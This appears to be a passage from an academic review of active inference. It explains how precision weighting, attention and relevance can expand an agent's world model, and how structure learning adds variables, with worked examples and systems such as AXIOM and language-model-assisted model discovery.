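Suppose an agent's estimate of some quantity is $\mu$, with precision $\pi_0$, and it receives a reading $o$ with precision $\pi$. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate as

$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{\pi}{\pi_0 + \pi}\,(o - \mu)$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and the fraction in front of it sets how much that error changes the belief. With a prior estimate of 0 and a prior precision of 1, a reading of 10 moves the belief to 8 if the reading's precision is 4, but only to 2 if its precision is 0.25.

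Low precision slows learning but doesn't always stop it. The precisions of independent readings add up, so sixteen readings of 10, each with precision 0.25, also move the belief to 8.

Light and darkness have no variance in this sense, so the rooms need a different formula. In Parr and Friston's *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* (2017), the agent raises the probability of each observation to a power $\zeta$ and rescales the results to add up to one. A $\zeta$ of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a $\zeta$ of 0 makes every observation equally likely.

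In the machine room, seeing the light multiplies the odds that the machine is the bright kind by $9^{\zeta}$. With full precision, one sighting takes the agent from even odds to nine to one. At a precision of 0.1, each sighting multiplies the odds by about 1.25, and the agent needs ten more sightings of light than of darkness to reach the same confidence. At a precision of 0, the agent treats the machine room as a second coin room and stays at even odds however many times it looks.

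Parr and Friston also give the agent one precision for how predictably the world changes and another for its plans. The second is the inverse temperature that determined how strictly Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's agent followed its scores. Raising it can therefore narrow where an agent goes, even if the agent trusts its senses completely.

### Estimating precision, and attention as the result

An agent seldom knows in advance how noisy its senses are. As *Bayesian theories of consciousness* notes, it has to infer precision from the data. The basic method is to measure how widely observations scatter around predictions. But a large error can mean either that the reading was noisy, in which case the agent should trust it less, or that the world has changed, in which case the agent should trust it more. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues,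 2014) describes a model that handles this by also estimating how fast the hidden quantity is changing. Errors suggest change if they keep pointing the same way and noise if they cancel out.

Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, proposed that attention is this process of inferring precision. On their account, an agent attends to a signal by treating it as precise, which gives its errors more influence. They simulated two familiar effects: spatial attention, in which a cue indicates where a target will probably appear, and biased competition, in which several stimuli compete and attention favours one of them.

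Brown and Friston (2013), in *The functional anatomy of attention*, looked for the mechanism in magnetic recordings of brain activity. In their model, a cue raises the gain on signals from the expected location, and a target that appears elsewhere makes the brain revise that setting. When they compared models of the recordings, they found it almost certain that differences in the gain of one class of brain cell contributed to the responses. In their theory, those cells signal prediction errors.

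In another test, precision was the right kind of quantity to look at, but the theory did not correctly predict which precisions would rise. In *Active inference and oculomotor pursuit*, people followed a moving target with their eyes, and the researchers fitted a model to the eye movements. When the target moved noisily, the estimated precisions changed by a factor of roughly 60, while no other parameter changed by more than 14. People seemed to attend more closely to both the sensory signal and the motion, whereas the researchers had expected them to rely less on their predictions about the motion and leave sensory precision unchanged.

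### Reweighting data and going to get more

*Working memory, attention, and salience in active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2017) separates two processes that are both called "attention". The first gives more weight to precise evidence, which changes the effect of data that are already arriving. The second, which corresponds to epistemic value, directs the agent towards actions that would bring in informative new data, such as looking at a particular place.

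The first example shows how the two can differ. For a bell curve, the expected information gain from a reading is

$$\mathrm{IG} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)$$

If an agent with a prior precision of 1 takes three readings, each of precision 4, the first gives 1.16 bits of information, the second 0.42 and the third 0.27. The signal is equally reliable each time, but the agent has less left to learn from it. A poor signal can provide a lot of information if the agent knows very little. With a prior precision of only 0.01, a reading of precision 0.25 would give 2.35 bits.

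Parr and Friston simulated both processes in an agent looking at a scene with four stimuli, each of which had one of three identities and could change at random. The agent had no preferences, so it moved its eyes only to reduce uncertainty. It looked less often at a location where it believed its vision was imprecise, and more often at a stimulus it believed was especially likely to change. After looking at a stimulus, it tended not to look back until enough time had passed for the stimulus to have changed.

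They compare this to the joke about a drunkard who looks for a lost key under a streetlamp because the light is better there. They consider his search optimal, since looking in the dark would tell him little. That is true only if his beliefs about the light are correct. An agent that wrongly believes a place is dark will neglect it because it expects to learn little there.

Parr and Friston also suggest that their account dissolves the dark-room problem, because a well-lit room offers more precise information. Their simulation supports this for an agent with no preferences, but it doesn't cover an agent that wants darkness. Good light alone also wouldn't make a room interesting, since the agent could see perfectly in the sealed room and still have nothing to learn there.

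An agent can change precision as part of a plan. *A World unto Itself* (2019) describes paying attention to a signal, or turning it down, as a covert mental action that belongs to a policy. An agent could then decide to listen harder just as it decides to walk across a room.

Raising the precision of one channel can lower that of others. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) simulates an agent that senses bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, and can make the channel for its most pressing need more reliable. Precision here is the probability that a channel reports the true level of a need, and the total across channels is fixed. If three channels averaged 0.7, raising one to 0.9 would leave 0.6 each for the other two. Bayes' rule doesn't require a fixed total, but an agent with limited attention would need something like it, and could attend to more channels only by attending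 less to each.

### How a channel stays ignored

With the mild preference for darkness, 0.6, precision can keep an agent away from something it could learn about. The agent again plans one step ahead, and the sealed room still scores 0.737, where lower is better. Precision affects only the information gain the agent expects from the machine.

| Precision assigned to sight in the machine room | Believed chance that a look indicates the right setting | Information gain, in bits | Score for the machine room |
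|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.905 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.498 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.841 |
| 0.1 | 0.555 | 0.009 | 1.021 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.029 |

If the agent believes the precision of its sight is below about 0.65, it goes to the sealed room and never enters the machine room. Its sight may actually be perfect, but it won't find out, because it could only learn this in the machine room.

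To recover, the agent must first be able to revise its precision. Designers often fix precisions for convenience. *Bistable perception, precision and neuromodulation* (2022), for example, assumes that the agent's prior beliefs about precision are "themselves infinitely precise", which means that no evidence can change them.

Suppose an agent can learn a sensor's precision, and starts by assuming it is 0.25 when it is really 4. The agent's confidence in that guess can be measured as a number of imaginary earlier readings, whose squared errors it averages with those of the real readings. The table gives the agent's typical estimate of the precision if it can compare the real readings with the true value of the quantity being sensed.

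| Confidence in the first guess | After 10 real readings | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 imaginary readings | 0.47 | 1.69 | 3.48 |
| 1,000 imaginary readings | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Unlimited | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A learner with modest confidence recovers, and a very confident one takes far longer, but both need readings to keep arriving. A camera that is always on supplies them even when the agent isn't paying attention. If the agent has to visit a place to get readings, low precision leads to fewer visits, which keeps the precision low.

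An agent can escape this loop if it values learning about its own precision. Suppose it thinks its sight is equally likely to work normally in the machine room or to be useless there. If it counts what it could learn about its sight as well as about the machine, the first look is worth 0.27 bits. An agent without preferences would go and look, but one with a preference of 0.6 for darkness would not, because the look would have to be worth slightly more, 0.29 bits, to outweigh the attraction of the sealed room. So even an agent that doubts its own precision settings may not check them if it prefers to do something else.

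### Signals the model has no variable for

Raising the precision of a neglected signal can extend an agent's coverage by making distant or unfamiliar situations worth visiting. It cannot extend the agent's scope in the same way, because precision multiplies a prediction error, and the agent can compute an error only for something it predicts. In the coin room, an agent with no variable for the speed of the throw has no speed error to amplify. Whatever precision it assigns to the light, its prediction will stay at one half.

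A possible exception is that a signal the agent represents can carry traces of something it doesn't. For example, a robot might track a room's usual temperature with a thermometer of precision 4, while a heater that the robot doesn't represent shifts each reading up or down by 3 degrees at random. The robot's errors then have a variance of 9.25, with 0.25 from the thermometer and 9 from the heater.

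If the robot estimates precision accurately, it will get 0.11. With its usual prior, a reading of 10 will then move its belief only from 0 to about 1. This is the right response given its model, since it can't predict the heater. But it also gives less weight to the readings that might have led it to discover the heater.

Suppose instead the designer had fixed the precision at 4. Errors of 3 degrees would then be six times the expected size, and would keep recurring. The robot would estimate the room's usual temperature less accurately, but it would have strong evidence that something was missing from its model. A learner that also checked its errors for patterns might notice the heater at either setting, if the heater stayed on long enough to leave a pattern.

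Precision can therefore affect whether an agent notices a gap in its model, but neither setting would add a variable for the heater. We can infer that precision does not itself expand what the model represents, although precise signals can give the agent a reason to look for new variables.

### Switching to a simpler strategy

The philosopher Andy Clark gives precision another role. A baseball fielder could try to catch a high ball by estimating its speed, angle and spin and calculating where it will land. A simpler method is to run so that the ball appears to rise at a steady rate, which brings the fielder to the right spot without that calculation.

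In *Putting predictive processing, body, and world together again*, Clark argues that precision can switch the brain between such methods. Errors with very low precision have little influence and don't engage higher-level representations, so changing precision also changes which circuits the brain uses. His *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing* contrasts the view that the brain selects the best hypothesis about its sensory data with a view that gives more weight to action, which can change the data to match a prediction.

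This helps with one problem of a large world model, the time it takes to search, because the agent could ignore most of the model whenever a simple rule will do. But the errors it ignores are also the ones that would train the rest of the model. A fielder who catches every ball by keeping its apparent motion steady gets no errors from which to learn about air resistance. The agent also needs to already have both methods and some way to tell which one suits the situation.

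### Relevance as whatever makes a difference

Linson, Clark and colleagues (2018) claim in *The Active Inference Approach to Ecological Perception* that active inference dissolves the frame problem. In their account, an agent acting from habit responds the same way in every context and does not respond to anything newly significant. At other times, it considers a range of policies and scores each by its expected free energy. The information-seeking part of the score makes some observations significant, and the agent's preferences make some of them relevant to what it wants.

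The main step in their argument is that the agent never screens information for relevance beforehand, so it doesn't need a separate search through everything it knows. Information becomes relevant if and only if it changes the agent's model or leads it to choose a new policy. For example, when a person tries a broken doorknob, the failed attempt lowers their estimate of the chance that turning it will open the door. Another policy then scores better, without the person consulting a list of facts about doors.

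Dennett's first robot shows the problem with this definition. It knew that the bomb was on the wagon, but this changed neither its model nor its plan. By Linson and colleagues' standard, the bomb was therefore irrelevant until it exploded. They acknowledge that failing to take in new information may be harmful, but that concedes the difficulty. Their definition identifies only the information that did affect the agent, so it doesn't solve the frame problem of how the agent can be affected by the information that *ought* to affect it.

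A better reply on their behalf is that expected free energy depends on a plan's consequences. If the robot's model links the wagon to the bomb, the explosion will count against moving the wagon without anyone labelling the bomb as relevant. If each variable also depends on only a few others, the robot can follow those links and ignore the colour of the walls. This works for facts and links that the agent already represents, as long as there are few enough of them to follow in time.

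Reynolds thinks the claimed solution is closer to a redescription of the problem. Listing an organism's priors would be an enormous task, and no one has shown that an artificial agent built this way behaves flexibly in an open environment. He also objects to Linson and colleagues' view of habit, drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence. Master chess players can play at their usual level even when they have to move very fast while doing something else. For Dreyfus, such trained habits let an expert see what is relevant, so they can't be the state in which an agent is closed to what is relevant.

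### Precision as a way to ignore things

Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and John Vervaeke gave precision the central role in *Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization* (2022). "Relevance realization" is Vervaeke's term for the ability to pick out what matters from far too much information. According to *Exploring the Mind*, an interview with Vervaeke, the paper attributes this ability to trade-offs in precision weighting.

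An agent doesn't have time to examine everything before discarding what it doesn't need, so it has to ignore most things with little effort. Low precision makes this possible, because weakly weighted errors die out before they cause much further processing. How much to ignore depends on the situation, so the agent has to keep adjusting the balance, for example between exploring and using what it already knows.

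The obvious objection is that the agent must know what matters before it can set the right precision. The best answer is that the agent can learn precision from how reliable a signal has been in the past, without inspecting every item each time. However, a reliable signal can still be unimportant. If an agent hears the hum of a fan and the ticking of a bomb equally clearly, precision alone gives it no reason to attend to the ticking over the hum.

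Human eye movements also support this. *Attention as foraging for information and value* compared two explanations of where people look when choosing between options. Whether people looked back at a number depended on how large the number was. This shouldn't happen if they only wanted to see accurately, but it is consistent with them trying to reduce their uncertainty about what the options were worth. The researchers think active inference could account for this, but it would need to represent value as well as the precision of what people saw.

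One defence therefore combines several parts of the theory, starting with prior probabilities. Someone in a kitchen expects kettles and cups, and doesn't have to consider submarines. Priors are not enough, since smoke is unlikely in a kitchen but highly relevant when it appears. The smoke produces a prediction error, and precision determines whether the person takes the error seriously or dismisses it as a trick of the light. Planning then compares what would happen if the person stayed or left.

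This is the strongest of the three solutions because it doesn't rely on one part to solve the whole problem. It still needs a model that contains smoke, fire and the consequences of staying. Someone who had never heard of fire could register the smoke as a prediction error, but no arrangement of priors and precisions would lead them to leave.

Vervaeke goes further in *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*, a talk about the 2022 paper. He argues that relevance comes before representation, so manipulating representations cannot explain relevance. Any representation of a cup already selects some of its features, such as its shape or whether it is empty, and leaves out countless others. On this view, precision can help an agent choose among the features it has, but something else must have selected those features.

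### Attention that precision does not explain

Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017), in *Attention in the predictive mind*, accept that expected precision explains several facts about attention, but object to using it to explain all of them. Their difficult case is voluntary attention. In a 1975 experiment, Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen superimposed two films on one screen, and viewers could follow either at will. Neither film has to be clearer or more reliable than the other, so the expected precision of the signals doesn't explain why a viewer follows one rather than the other.

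A defender can answer that deciding to follow a film is a covert action that raises the precision of its signals, as in *A World unto Itself*. Raising precision explains how the choice takes effect, but the reason for the choice has to come from the preferences or goals that make one policy score better than another, such as the goal of following an experimenter's instruction.

Searching for an object raises a related problem. Someone looking for a red cup is predicting red, so the cup should produce less error than the objects around it. If attention amplifies large errors, it will draw the person to those objects instead of the cup. Howard Bowman and colleagues raised a similar difficulty in 2013, and Clark replied that the brain first makes a quick, provisional detection of the target and then raises precision there. This is plausible, but it means some other process must make a first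 judgement of relevance before precision is raised.

In both cases the viewer already represents everything involved. The objection is that precision can't always choose among represented items. This objection would apply even to an agent whose model contained every variable it could ever need.

### Needs as a source of relevance

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, think the free energy principle is useful but incomplete. In their view, information in the sense of a statistical correlation between an organism and its surroundings does not by itself make anything matter to the organism, and using an internal model to pick out what matters brings back the frame problem.

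They argue that living things avoid this because they can die. An organism is a network of processes that keep each other going, and the network falls apart if they stop. The organism also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings when harm is approaching. Food is therefore good and poison bad from the organism's own point of view, and relevance is part of what it perceives.

Minimising free energy doesn't guarantee any of this. Kiverstein and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe two swinging pendulums as inferring each other's states. They call for models of agents that choose actions by their expected free energy, and cite a simulated bacterium that learned to move towards food. For robots, which have no metabolism to maintain, they suggest that self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving could play a similar role.

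Critics reply that the principle is the wrong tool for modelling such agents. They argue that an organism's history shapes what it becomes, but a system that keeps returning to a steady state loses the effects of its history. They also say the mathematics assumes a symmetrical relation between agent and environment, whereas real agents actively regulate that relation. Kiverstein and colleagues answer the point about history by appealing to systems that hover near several stable states without settling into any, but they acknowledge that no one has yet built the models this would require.

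Their proposal explains what could make some of the things an agent represents matter more than others. It could also help, up to a point, with things the agent doesn't represent. A robot whose battery drains quickly in one corridor has a reason to investigate, even if it has no concept of the magnetic field responsible. Because it needs power, it can tell that something there matters, but not what that thing is.

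### Where new hypotheses come from

Reynolds identifies the gap that matters most for widening an agent's world model, which is that Bayes' rule, priors and precisions don't produce new hypotheses. Bayes' rule specifies how the agent should redistribute its confidence among the hypotheses it already has, and priors and precisions affect which one it favours. Creative problem-solving often depends on producing a new hypothesis, which philosophers call abduction.

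Reynolds's example is Sherlock Holmes in "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", who sees a ventilation shaft and thinks of a snake. Once Holmes has the idea, he can weigh it against the evidence, and a Bayesian account may describe that weighing perfectly well. Reynolds asks why Holmes thought of a snake at all, out of indefinitely many possibilities. He suggests that practical knowledge of what bodies can do narrows the options, and doubts that anyone has shown how to express this in Bayesian mathematics.

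Defenders have two main replies. The first treats abduction as Bayesian model selection, in which the agent compares whole models as well as hypotheses within a model. Reynolds responds that selecting from a range of models does not explain the range itself, and that abduction, as the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described it, is not a search for the optimal choice. The second reply is that an agent always observes outcomes and only their causes are hidden, so finding the right cause is the ordinary problem of inference.

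That second reply works if the agent can consider the right cause. Orseau and colleagues' knowledge-seeking agent can do so in any computable world, but a practical agent has far fewer hypotheses. Methods that add variables to a model try to supply the missing causes, and they need a way to propose new variables as well as to weight the ones they have.

Reynolds also examines the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's claim that a system needs access only to its model and its sensory input to minimise its errors. Dennett's robots had both and still failed. But Reynolds acknowledges that they didn't use predictive processing, so the story doesn't refute Hohwy.

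### Whether any algorithm could do it

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), including Vervaeke, reject computational solutions altogether. They note that an algorithm needs a well-defined problem, with a fixed set of symbols and rules for using them, but organisms don't encounter problems in that form. Before an organism can apply any rules, it has to turn a vague situation into a definite problem, which means deciding what is relevant. They conclude that no algorithm can fully capture this ability, which they trace to the way living things build and maintain themselves.

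This argument is mainly about things an organism does not represent, since it concerns how the organism gets a set of symbols at all. If it is sound, adjusting precision is the wrong kind of solution, because precision works within a problem that someone has already defined.

The argument is weaker as a prediction about what machines will do. An algorithm might handle most situations well without a complete account of relevance. Neural networks also form many of their own internal features during training, so the designer doesn't have to choose every symbol. The prediction would need evidence that this kind of learning stops short in practice, and the impossibility of a complete formal account doesn't show where it would stop.

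A more recent critique, *What active inference still can't do* (2025), is directed at active inference in particular. It examines a new proposed solution to the relevance problem, along with earlier attempts, and finds that none adequately explains how cognitive agents pick out relevant information, even in seemingly new situations. Without such an explanation, active inference lacks what would be strong evidence that it is a complete theory of cognition.

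The same paper holds that every other framework in cognitive science has failed here too, so its criticism gives no reason to expect better from a curiosity reward or any other rival. An engineer might also reply that people built working steam engines before they had a good theory of heat, and that an agent could cope with relevance before anyone can explain how. That is possible, but confidence in such an agent would have to come from watching it meet things its designers left out of its model, because its precisions could look sensible whether or not it can cope with relevance.

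## Letting the model add new variables

Neither information gain nor precision gives an agent new hypotheses. If a variable appears in none of the agent's hypotheses, it adds nothing to expected information gain, so the agent has no reason to look for it.

Structure learning means adding, merging or deleting variables in a model rather than tuning its existing parameters. It requires a way to generate candidate variables, which is the harder part, and a rule for deciding which to keep.

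### Accuracy minus complexity

Suppose a lamp is on in 40 of 50 odd-numbered steps and 10 of 50 even-numbered steps. An agent that describes the lamp by a single rate will estimate a one-half chance that it is on at every step. An agent with separate rates for odd and even steps would predict the lamp's state much better.

To compare the two models, the agent can use model evidence, the probability that each model gave to the data in advance, averaged over its prior for the parameters. For data $D$ and a model $m$ with parameters $\theta$, the logarithm of the evidence splits into two parts:

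$$\log_2 P(D \mid m) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(\theta \mid D, m)}\big[\log_2 P(D \mid \theta, m)\big]}_{\text{accuracy}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[P(\theta \mid D, m)\,\|\,P(\theta \mid m)\big]}_{\text{complexity}}$$

Accuracy measures how well the model fits the data once the agent has learned the parameters, and complexity measures how far the data moved those parameters from the prior. Log evidence is also the negative of the data's surprise, so free energy bounds it.

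If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the evidence for a single rate is $1/\big[(n+1)\binom{n}{k}\big]$, where $k$ of the $n$ steps are lit. The evidence for two rates is the product of two such terms, one for the odd steps and one for the even steps.

| Lit steps, odd and even | Model | Accuracy, in bits | Complexity, in bits | Log evidence, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | One rate | −100.7 | 2.3 | −103.0 |
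| 40 and 10 | Two rates | −73.6 | 4.3 | **−77.9** |
| 25 and 25 | One rate | −100.7 | 2.3 | **−103.0** |
| 25 and 25 | Two rates | −101.4 | 3.6 | −105.0 |

In the first case the evidence favours the extra variable by 25 bits, or about 37 million to 1. In the second it favours the simpler model by 2 bits, or about 4 to 1. An agent that follows this rule will widen its model when the data support an extra variable and prune the model when they don't.

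The rule can miss a real difference when there is little data. If the lamp is on in 60% of odd steps and 40% of even ones, the evidence still favours a single rate by 1.4 to 1 after 20 steps. After 100 steps, it favours two rates by 1.8 to 1. An agent that rarely visits a place may therefore keep too simple a model of it.

The complexity term also measures how much the agent has learned about the parameters. Each bit of this learning counts against a model when models are compared by evidence, but adds to an information-gain reward. An agent that chose between models by how much it could learn about their parameters would therefore tend to choose needlessly large ones.

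An agent can also mislead itself by inventing candidate variables after seeing the data. There are about $5 \times 10^{28}$ ways to divide 100 steps into two groups of 50, and one of them puts every lit step in one group and every dark step in the other. Judged alone, that division would be favored over the single rate by about $4 \times 10^{27}$ to 1, even if a fair coin decided whether the lamp was lit at each step. The agent has to spread its prior belief over all the divisions it would have been willing to consider. If it does so evenly, the single rate is favored over the perfect division by about 13 to 1.

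### Spare states

The simplest way to supply candidates is to give the agent blank ones. In *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020) simulated an agent that saw eight kinds of animal, each with a different combination of size, colour, and wings or gills. Its model had one column per animal, which recorded how likely each feature was. Some columns started out blank, meaning that they predicted all features about equally.

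A blank column gives each of the eight combinations a probability of about 1 in 8. A learned column gives its own animal's combination a probability near 1 and the others near 0. Nobody tells the agent which animal it is looking at, but the matching column best explains a familiar animal, while a blank column best explains an unfamiliar one. The agent then starts counting the unfamiliar animal's features in that blank column.

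When the agent's knowledge lacked one animal, it reached 100% accuracy after about 50 exposures. When it lacked all four birds, it did well in six of eight runs, but in the other two it confused parrots with hawks and learned only a general concept of large birds. An agent that started with eight blank columns averaged 81% accuracy after 2,000 observations.

Smith and colleagues also tested whether the agent could work out how many concepts it needed. They showed it between two and seven kinds of animal, then compared the evidence for keeping different sets of columns. Over 100 runs for each number of animals, the agent kept the right number of columns 80 times with five animals and 56 times with seven, but never with two or three. With two, it kept several duplicate columns for "bird" and "fish". When the researchers supplied the correct features of every animal in advance, the agent was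 right every time. So the rule for keeping columns worked, and the failures came from columns the agent had learned poorly.

This widens the model only up to a limit that the designers set. Smith and colleagues call it "effective" expansion because the number of columns never changes. They also fixed the features beforehand, as they acknowledge, so two birds that differed only in their song would share a column.

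### Priors with no fixed number of causes

Nonparametric priors remove the fixed number of slots. The best known is the Chinese restaurant process, which imagines customers entering a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to a constant, $\alpha$. After $n$ customers, the chance that the next one starts a new table is

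$$\frac{\alpha}{n + \alpha}$$

In a world model, the customers are observations and the tables are their hidden causes. The agent combines the prior probability of each cause with how well that cause explains the observation. An unusual observation can therefore add a new cause even late in learning, when the prior makes a new one unlikely.

With $\alpha = 1$, the expected number of causes under the prior is about 5 after 100 observations and 10 after 10,000. This number has no upper limit, but every cause is described by the same features. If the designer describes each observation by its colour and size, the agent can keep discovering new clusters of colour and size, but it can't add other variables.

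### Pruning without refitting

An agent that only added causes would soon have too many. Fitting every possible smaller model to the data again would be slow, but it can often avoid this with Bayesian model reduction, which Friston, Parr and Zeidman (2018), in *Bayesian model reduction*, describe as a fast way to score models that differ only in their priors. The agent fits a large model once. For a smaller model with prior $\tilde P(\theta)$ in place of $P(\theta)$, the ratio of the evidence is

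$$\frac{P(D \mid \tilde m)}{P(D \mid m)} = \mathbb{E}_{P(\theta \mid D, m)}\left[\frac{\tilde P(\theta)}{P(\theta)}\right]$$

The lamp's single-rate model is the two-rate model with its rates forced to be equal. Before any data, the probability density for the difference between the rates is 1 at zero. After 25 lit steps in each group, it is about 4 at zero. The ratio of these densities gives the same 4 to 1 as before, without fitting the single-rate model.

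*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) builds on this method to make an agent curious about structure. The agent estimates how much each plan would reveal about which of several candidate models is correct, then gathers the data that would best distinguish them. This extends information gain from parameters to whole models. However, each candidate is a reduced version of a model the agent has already learned, so the agent can discover that a connection is unnecessary but can't find one that the larger model lacked. The paper describes its method as only a small part of the challenge.

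### AXIOM

*AXIOM* (2025), from VERSES AI and several universities, combines growth and merging in an agent that learns simple video games from pixels. Its model has four parts. The first groups pixels into objects, the second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, and the third holds a library of simple motions such as falling or bouncing. The fourth learns to predict motion and reward from the situation, including the agent's action and the nearest other object.

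Each part is a collection of components, and all four grow by the same rule. When an observation $y$ arrives, the agent computes how well each existing component $c$ explains it, as an expected log probability $\ell_c$. It adds a new component if

$$\max_c \ell_c < \log p_0(y) + \log \alpha$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the probability of the observation under an empty component. This is a version of the Chinese restaurant rule that always takes the likeliest option instead of choosing at random, and each part has a maximum size.

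Every 500 frames, the agent looks for overlapping components in the fourth part and tries merging them. It generates data from the model, computes its bound on the evidence for the rewards and motions in that data, and keeps a merge if the bound doesn't get worse. Merging lets the agent generalise. For example, after it has lost points each time the ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, it can combine those events into a rule that covers the whole edge.

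The researchers tested AXIOM on ten games of their own design, with 10,000 steps per game and ten runs each. They compared it with two neural-network agents, BBF and DreamerV3.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
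| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |

AXIOM had the highest average of the three agents in six of the ten games, tied for the highest in two, and had the lowest in Drive and Cross. It used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. BBF and DreamerV3 improved with more training, so the result is about how fast the agents learn, in games built around the kind of objects AXIOM expects.

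Removing the information-gain term raised AXIOM's average score in eight of the ten games, though most of the gains were within the normal spread between runs. The term sometimes sent the agent to informative places where it lost points. The growth rule adds components in response to whatever the agent sees, with or without this term, so curiosity can at most lead the agent to more surprising things. The model's structure also affects curiosity. In Cross, early merging left the agent with less to learn and discouraged it from exploring.

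AXIOM can add parts to its model that represent nothing new. When the researchers changed the colours of all the objects halfway through a game, the agent added new object types and had to relearn how the objects moved.

AXIOM's designers also chose the ten numbers that describe each object: two for position, two for velocity, three for colour, two for extent, and one for how long the object has been out of sight. AXIOM can add types up to its cap, but it can't add an eleventh number. If magnets in a game looked exactly like other blocks, AXIOM would have no place to record which blocks were magnetic. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) notes that the built-in assumptions suit arcade games, and the AXIOM team lists having to engineer these assumptions as AXIOM's main limitation.

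The obvious next step is a version of AXIOM that learns its own assumptions, but none has appeared. VERSES AI (2026) announced in June that it was discontinuing its AI operations. A robot that learns its own model structure from high-level goals is still an ideal that motivates current work, according to *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026).

*Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* made a smaller advance in September 2026. After 600 steps, its method deletes unneeded hidden states and every part of the model that refers to them, and the agent continues for another 400 steps with the smaller model. Smith and colleagues' agent would have blanked those states and kept them for later. Deletion reduces the computation needed to run the model, but it leaves no spare states for anything new.

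### Networks that keep their size and change their features

Most large neural networks have no growth rule and don't explicitly calculate evidence. DreamerV3, for example, had 420 million parameters in every game, before and after training. A network of fixed size can still change what it represents as it trains. If it receives enough of the lamp's history, it can learn to track odd and even steps even though nobody listed that distinction.

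A network's scope can therefore change even if its number of parameters is fixed. But that number limits how much the network can hold at once, and new features may overwrite old ones. Training also produces only features that help with its objective. For example, nothing in the training of Pathak and colleagues' curious agent pushed it to represent things unrelated to its own actions.

*Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) relaxes the size limit. It starts from a DreamerV3-style network that summarises each situation as a list of numbers, and adds a learned mask that selects the numbers each task needs. The list can get longer as new tasks bring new mechanisms. Unlike a new AXIOM component, an added number has no template, so training can give it any meaning that helps with the task, but that meaning is harder for a person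 to interpret.

### Language models as a source of candidates

In 2026 several groups turned to language models for the missing ideas. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, describes an agent that keeps a small pool of models, each written as explicit equations, and repeats these steps:

1. It chooses the experiment on which the models disagree most, runs it and updates their weights.
2. It checks whether the best model predicts well enough.
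3. If not, it shows a language model the data and asks for new models, which may be small changes to existing ones.
4. It fits the new models, computes their evidence and keeps the best of the pool.

Here the agent uses information gain to choose experiments. When a prediction fails, it uses structure learning to search for new variables.

In one test, the agent had to predict the blood sugar of simulated diabetes patients. Each simulation had 13 hidden variables, and the agent saw only noisy readings of glucose and insulin. It started with four simple models and could add hidden states, up to six per model. After three experiments on one patient, it had a six-state model, with new states for the lingering effect of insulin and the delay in the glucose sensor. Across 30 patients, it predicted the results of new meals and doses more accurately than the alternatives Murphy tried, given the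 same number of experiments.

Most of these tests approximate the evidence with a formula that penalises each parameter by half the logarithm of the number of observations. For the lamp with 25 lit steps in each group, this formula would favour the simpler model by 10 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so an agent using it can be slower to add a variable. The agent can also settle on the wrong model. In one simulated chemical reaction, the rate followed a power of the concentration, but after 15 experiments the agent had chosen a curve that levels off. Its error was more than twice the limit for passing, while a rival program that searches for equations passed.

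*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) gives the agent even less to start with. The researchers tested the agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which a player must discover the objects, the rules and the goal. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a program that defines types of object, their properties and how they change, and revises it whenever a prediction fails.

The agent decides where to look for a missing variable by counting what happens to each type of object after each action in each context. These games have no randomness, so if the same combination of object type, action and context leads to different results, the agent must be ignoring something that matters. It ranks these combinations by unexplained entropy, asks the language model for a distinction that would separate the results, and keeps the distinction if it lowers the entropy. For the lamp, the agent would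 find 100 bits of unexplained entropy, and separating odd from even steps would lower that to about 74.

The full system scored 78.4% on a measure of efficiency relative to human players, and completed 20 of the 25 games. The same language model scored 1.5% without the system. Without the part that tracks uncertainty about the effects of actions, the system scored 58.2% and completed only 12 games, often because the agent repeated familiar moves and never tested the interaction it needed to discover. This is good evidence that tracking uncertainty helps an agent find new variables, provided that something can propose them.

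The work by Courtis and colleagues is weaker evidence about noisy worlds, and they limit their claims to deterministic games. A fair coin also gives different results under the same conditions, so an agent using this method would take the variation as a sign of a missing variable and keep searching for one. In a random world, the agent would also need a penalty for complexity, or it could accept divisions as meaningless as the perfect division in the lamp example.

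Other systems use different checks. *ADVENT* (2026) uses a language model to invent new properties and relations when a logic program can't explain a set of examples, then runs each definition to check whether it separates positive examples from negative ones. The agent in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) guesses hidden rules about arrangements of blocks. It keeps a revised guess only if its score improves, and picks its next experiment by information gain.

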